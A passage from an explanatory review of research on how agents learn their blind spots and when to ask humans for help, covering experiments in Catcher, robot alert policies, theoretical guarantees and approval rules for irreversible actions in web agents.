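*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows that it matters how far an intervention is extended. Cai and colleagues also apply each human intervention to predicted future states, but they do so to improve the policy rather than to map errors. They assume that the human would prefer the same correction in each of those states. In their analysis, a longer horizon covers more of the risky states that the agent would visit on its own, but makes this assumption less likely to hold. In a driving simulator, success rose as they extended the horizon from two steps to four (0.4 seconds), then leveled off and fell. With a real person supervising, their agent reached its destination in 76% of test runs after 10,000 training steps, compared with 46% for the best other method. All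 their experiments took place in simulation, where predicting the next second is relatively easy.

### Adding corrections to demonstrations

The second improvement concerns demonstrations. Reviewing the mismatches had made things worse, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried adding new states instead. They imagine a team that already has some demonstrations and then asks the oracle to supervise for a limited time.

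In Catcher, Ramakrishnan and colleagues kept 250 labels from demonstrations and added increasing numbers of labels from corrections. The F1-score on observations with labels rose considerably, since corrections contain no mismatch noise and Dawid-Skene can separate them more easily. The classifier also improved on new observations, and the agent earned much more reward than with demonstrations alone. In Flappy Bird, adding corrections to 1,000 labels from demonstrations also raised the reward.

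In the Catcher reward test, however, the added corrections already included the spread labels from the first improvement, so the gain comes from both changes together. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also compare the mixture only with demonstrations, not with the same corrections alone. The experiment therefore supports adding supervision to demonstrations a team already has, but it gives no reason to collect demonstrations first if supervision is available from the start.

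## Would it work with imperfect people and outside games?

In all the experiments so far, the demonstrator played perfectly and the agent had mastered the simulator before transfer. Real drivers have habits, and training time is limited, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues repeated the demonstration experiment in Catcher without these conditions.

### Imperfect demonstrators and undertrained agents

Their suboptimal demonstrator picks at random among the acceptable actions in each state instead of always taking the best one. Their suboptimal agent trained in the simulator for only a limited time. The table gives the results with 50,000 labels. Aggregation accuracy is the share of observations that the Dawid-Skene algorithm classified correctly.

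| Demonstrator | Agent's policy | Aggregation accuracy | F1, seen | F1, unseen | Reward | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Optimal | 0.477 | 0.134 | 0.258 | 44.9 | 28.8% |
| Suboptimal | Optimal | 0.929 | 0.628 | 0.396 | −9.7 | 15.4% |
| Optimal | Suboptimal | 0.388 | 0.333 | 0.332 | 53.9 | 51.2% |
| Suboptimal | Suboptimal | 0.944 | 0.481 | 0.295 | 17.7 | 9.0% |

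Given a lot of data, blind spots are much easier to find when the demonstrator is less consistent. With a perfect demonstrator, Dawid-Skene only separates observations that have no mismatches from those that have some. A demonstrator who varies produces mismatches even on the left half of the screen, where all fruit is good. All safe observations then have a similar, fairly low share of mismatches, while blind spots have a much higher one, so the algorithm can separate them. With few labels, the two shares are hard to distinguish, and varied demonstrations give lower accuracy than consistent ones.

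Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that the classifier also did better with varied demonstrations than with optimal ones, with an AUC of 0.96 rather than 0.6. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen blind spot a higher score than a randomly chosen safe observation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Yet the agent with the nearly perfect ranking earned −9.7, while the agent whose ranking was little better than chance earned 44.9. The difference came from the threshold, which depends on the estimated share of blind spots. With varied demonstrations, Dawid-Skene estimated this share too low, so the agent asked too seldom. The problem worsened as the label budget grew, and the reward fell. With optimal demonstrations, the estimate was too high, and the resulting false alarms helped the agent avoid mistakes. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues gave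 both agents the true share, which no real agent would know, the one trained on varied demonstrations earned much more.

They therefore suggest combining the two kinds of data. The agent spent 33% of its labels on optimal demonstrations, to estimate how common blind spots are, and 67% on varied demonstrations, to learn where they are. It earned much more this way than with varied demonstrations alone. However, this requires a demonstrator who can play perfectly on request, the assumption they had set out to relax. The estimate from optimal demonstrations is also inaccurate, though it happens to err on the side of caution.

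An undertrained agent with an optimal demonstrator asks too often. In many safe observations, the agent always takes the same slightly inferior action while the demonstrator always takes the best one. These observations produce only mismatches, so Dawid-Skene cannot recognize them as safe, and the estimated share of blind spots rises. The agent's reward of 53.9 is the highest in the table, but rewards are only directly comparable between agents with the same simulator policy. In Catcher, an agent that moves toward bad fruit less reliably would score higher even if it never asked, so comparing 53.9 with 44.9 is misleading.

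In their abstract, Ramakrishnan and colleagues write that relaxing the two assumptions helped their models perform better. This is true for detection, where relaxing both raises the aggregation accuracy from 0.477 to 0.944 and improves both F1-scores. But the reward falls from 44.9 to 17.7. The agent also asks less, so by the same rough calculation as for Flappy Bird, it would score higher overall if asking at every step of a run were penalized by more than about 137 points. That would be a side effect of the low estimate, because the method does not weigh questions against errors.

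Later in the article, they write that relaxing both assumptions worked better than relaxing either one alone, but in the table this is true only of aggregation accuracy, and by a small margin (0.944 against 0.929). The F1-score on unseen observations is lower than with either assumption relaxed alone, and the reward is far below 53.9. They attribute the claimed improvement to varied demonstrations, which separate the classes, and to an undertrained policy, which raises the estimated share of blind spots and so makes the agent more cautious. But this agent asked at only 9.0% of its steps, less than any other in the table, and its reward fell as the number of labels grew.

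### Supervisors who make mistakes

The suboptimal demonstrator is still very good, because it never takes an unacceptable action. It may overtake when waiting would be better, but it never ignores an ambulance.

For corrections, the method also assumes that people never object without reason, so a single "unacceptable" label is enough to mark an observation as a blind spot. Suppose a real supervisor grabs the wheel needlessly once per hundred safe actions. A safe observation with a hundred labels then has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) of at least one false objection. The more often the car encounters a harmless situation, the more likely the model is to classify it as dangerous. An obvious fix would be to estimate the rate of false objections from the data, as the method already does for demonstrations.

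Ramakrishnan and colleagues leave tests with people to future work and expect further difficulties. People react slowly, so a correction may arrive after the action it concerns, and the agent has to work out which action the person meant. In one second, a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 meters and the scene may change.

People will also provide fewer labels than a program. At one label per second, 50,000 labels would take almost 14 hours without a break, for a game in which the agent perceives only three numbers. The agent could reduce the number of labels it needs through active learning, which means choosing the most informative situations to have labeled. But it can't request a label for an isolated state, because someone has to reach that state first. It would have to request whole trajectories and predict which would be most informative.

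The group had already dropped the infallible helper in its 2019 paper. In one of the two test games there, the agent learns to drive on a three-lane highway with cars and trucks but no ambulances. The simulated human can handle ambulances but drives badly near trucks. Nobody judges any actions, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues derive labels for both sides from comparisons:

- In the simulator, the system predicts what the human would do. Where that is much worse than the agent's action, it records a human blind spot.
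- In recordings of the human driving, the system looks for disagreements with the agent. If the human seems to rely on a feature that the agent ignores, and that feature is present, it records an agent blind spot. Otherwise it treats the disagreement as a human slip.

Neither data set reflects how common each kind of blind spot is in the real world, because the simulator mostly shows the human's weaknesses and the recordings mostly show the agent's. Let α<sub>h</sub> be the share of real situations that are blind spots for the human, α<sub>a</sub> the share that are blind spots for the agent, and α<sub>n</sub> the share that both can handle. The group equates the share of human blind spots in the simulator with α<sub>h</sub> / (α<sub>h</sub> + α<sub>n</sub>), and the share of agent blind spots in the recordings with α<sub>a</sub> / (α<sub>a</sub> + α<sub>n</sub>). Since the three shares add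 to 1, the equations have one solution. If the human fails in 20% of simulated situations and the agent in 10% of recorded ones, about 18% of real situations are blind spots for the human and about 8% for the agent. The equations leave out situations that neither can handle, such as an ambulance beside a truck for this pair of drivers.

Two classifiers then estimate the probability of a blind spot for the agent and for the human, and the agent acts unless its own probability is higher. In both games, the pair earned almost as much as with the best possible hand-off policy. When the simulated human also made random errors, performance declined, but less than with the other hand-off methods. This version solves an easier problem in one respect, because the agent can perceive ambulances but has learned to ignore them. The system can therefore find the neglected feature by studying what the human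 responds to, which would be impossible if nothing in the car's input reflected the presence of an ambulance.

More recent research by another group tested requests for help with real people. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 participants supervise a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. The participants also had to check the objects the robot detected, so they couldn't watch it all the time. The robot had learned from simulated missions when to send an alert. Its network learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a human intervention would help, because interventions don't always help, especially when they come from novices. In the comparison condition, a fixed rule sent an alert whenever the robot hardly moved or stopped covering new ground.

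With the learned policy, participants received 10.7 alerts per ten-minute session, compared with 17.0 under the fixed rule, and reported a lower workload. The robot also explored more area, 678 square meters instead of 596. Of the learned policy's alerts, 63% were followed by an intervention and measurable progress, compared with 47% under the fixed rule. The results are encouraging for mostly inexperienced supervisors, and they suggest that a policy for asking should take into account how useful the answer will be.

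The robot results transfer only partly to blind spots. After an alert, the robot took 11 seconds on average to resume effective exploration. That delay is acceptable for a stuck robot, but not for a car with an ambulance behind it. A stuck robot can also measure its own lack of progress, whereas a car that fails to notice an ambulance keeps moving along its route, so a policy based on progress would not trigger an alert.

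### From three numbers to a camera image

Dawid-Skene needs several labels per observation. It gets them in Catcher because the same observation recurs, but two camera images are almost never identical, so each would have only one label. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest grouping similar images first, or learning a compact description of the scene that captures what matters for the task regardless of appearance. A deep neural network could replace the random forest.

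If the car learned its compact description in a simulator without ambulances, the description might leave out vehicle color as irrelevant, and the method would lose a correlation it relies on.

A policy that relies on camera input can still transfer from simulation to the real world. In *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility* (2026), a driving policy trained for 200,000 steps in a simulated laboratory corridor avoided collisions in every real trial, using only a live camera feed. The real vehicle's path to the goal varied more from side to side than the simulated one's. But the developers had scanned the real corridor to build the simulation, so the test did not involve an unforeseen kind of obstacle.

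Learning when to ask for help is harder in unfamiliar conditions. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (2025), Danesh, Trinh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, including video games that the agent perceives as pixels and tasks for a robot arm. The agent first masters training tasks, then faces altered tasks with a simulated expert available, though it has never practiced with one. No method came first in more than three environments. In several environments, asking at random with a well-chosen frequency beat more sophisticated methods. This makes it more regrettable that the blind spot experiments did not include an agent that asks at random.

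Danesh and colleagues also trained policies in the test environments themselves, with the expert present, to decide when to ask for help. This improved results substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. In 15, these policies did better with raw observations than with only signals from inside the agent, such as its confidence in each action. An agent trained only to work alone therefore seems to have little usable information about its own limits. This supports Ramakrishnan and colleagues' decision to collect human feedback in the target environment.

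*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) also proves a mathematical guarantee for agents that ask for help. The agent starts with no knowledge and asks a mentor when a state is unlike those it has encountered before. Some errors may be irreparable, the number of possible states may be infinite, and the mentor may be imperfect. Under the guarantee, the average gap between the agent's reward and the mentor's can shrink to zero over time, while the agent asks at an ever smaller share of its steps.

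The guarantee weakens quickly as states become more complex. If states have *n* dimensions, the bound on the total gap after *T* steps grows roughly as *T*<sup>(2n+1)/(2n+2)</sup>. With ten dimensions, halving the bound on the average gap takes about four million (2<sup>22</sup>) times as many steps. If every pixel of a camera image were a dimension, the number of steps required would be impractically large.

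Blind spots pose a more basic problem for the theorem. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can measure how similar two states are, and that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones. But an ambulance and a white van may look identical to a car that can't perceive flashing lights. The car would then do near the ambulance what the mentor did near the van, and would have no reason to ask for help. So the theorem protects an agent in states it recognizes as unfamiliar, but not in those it mistakes for familiar ones.

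### Finding the missing feature

Even a perfect map of blind spots does not remove the agent's limitations. In the MIT News article on the 2018 and 2019 papers, Eric Eaton, a robotics researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, says the next challenge is to use the discovered blind spots to improve the robot's internal representation. If the map shows a cluster of errors around big white vehicles, an engineer knows where to look but still has to work out that the car needs to detect emergency lights.

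*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021), a later paper from part of the group, reverses the problem. An observer who perceives everything and knows the best policy watches a person or machine perform a task and infers which features they cannot perceive. This is difficult because people also make ordinary mistakes.

Their model assumes that the actor fills in each hidden feature with a guess and then acts as if the guess were true. With probability 1 − η, the actor takes the best action for the imagined situation, and with probability η a random one. Let *b* be a list of hidden features, and let *o*<sub>i</sub> be what remains of the true state at step *i* without them. Given the recorded data *D*, the probability of *b* and η is proportional to

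*P*(*b*) · *P*(η) · ∏<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>s</sub> *P*(*s* | *o*<sub>i</sub>) · π\*(*a*<sub>i</sub> | *s*, η).

The sum runs over the situations *s* the actor may have imagined, and π\* gives the probability of the action *a*<sub>i</sub> the actor took. A list of hidden features scores well if it makes the recorded actions look sensible.

The group tested this with real people in a mock kitchen. Participants studied a menu of three dishes for two minutes and then prepared 25 dishes from memory. The recipes called for salt and sugar, but nothing in the kitchen showed which was which. Of the 2,420 actions recorded, about 24% were errors. About 7% of all actions confused salt and sugar, and about 17% were other mistakes.

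The model had to infer which of the 14 ingredient locations participants couldn't identify, with at most three allowed. There were 470 possible answers, so a random guess would be right about 0.2% of the time. The model found exactly the right pair in about 30% of cases. It did much worse when the researchers fixed η at 1%, because it then treated ordinary mistakes as additional blind spots. The kitchen was a deliberately hard memory test, but it suggests that real people can fall far short of an oracle that never errs.

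Engineers could repair a car this way only if their list of candidate features included the missing one. If they had thought of emergency lights, they could have given the car a detector from the start. The method would be more useful when there are many candidates and new sensors are expensive, because it could show which ones are worth adding.

### Asking before irreversible actions

Kamar, whom Microsoft lists as managing director of its AI Frontiers Lab, has since worked on software agents that ask for human approval. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), which she co-wrote, describes a system that browses the web, writes code and handles files for a user. Its developers sort actions by whether they can be undone. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, while scrolling never does. Clicking a button sometimes has lasting effects, so a language model decides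 each time whether to ask. The computer-use agent in *Fara-1.5* (2026) likewise learned to stop before irreversible actions that the user has not authorized, and when a task is ambiguous or information is missing.

A rule based on the type of action can protect the user even when the agent is confidently wrong, because the agent doesn't have to recognize that anything is unusual. This suits software, where many actions are harmless and a pause does little harm. It would help a car much less, because driving on is an ordinary action that becomes dangerous only when there is an ambulance. A car that stopped for approval before every risky maneuver would also be a hazard.

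Magentic-UI can also ask the user for help when it is stuck. Mozannar and colleagues had no reliable signal for when to interrupt the user, a problem the blind spot experiments avoided by using a simulated oracle. They therefore wrote the instructions for asking after informally trying out the system. Human verdicts on the agent's actions could provide part of such a signal, but they would not show whether an interruption was worth the user's time.
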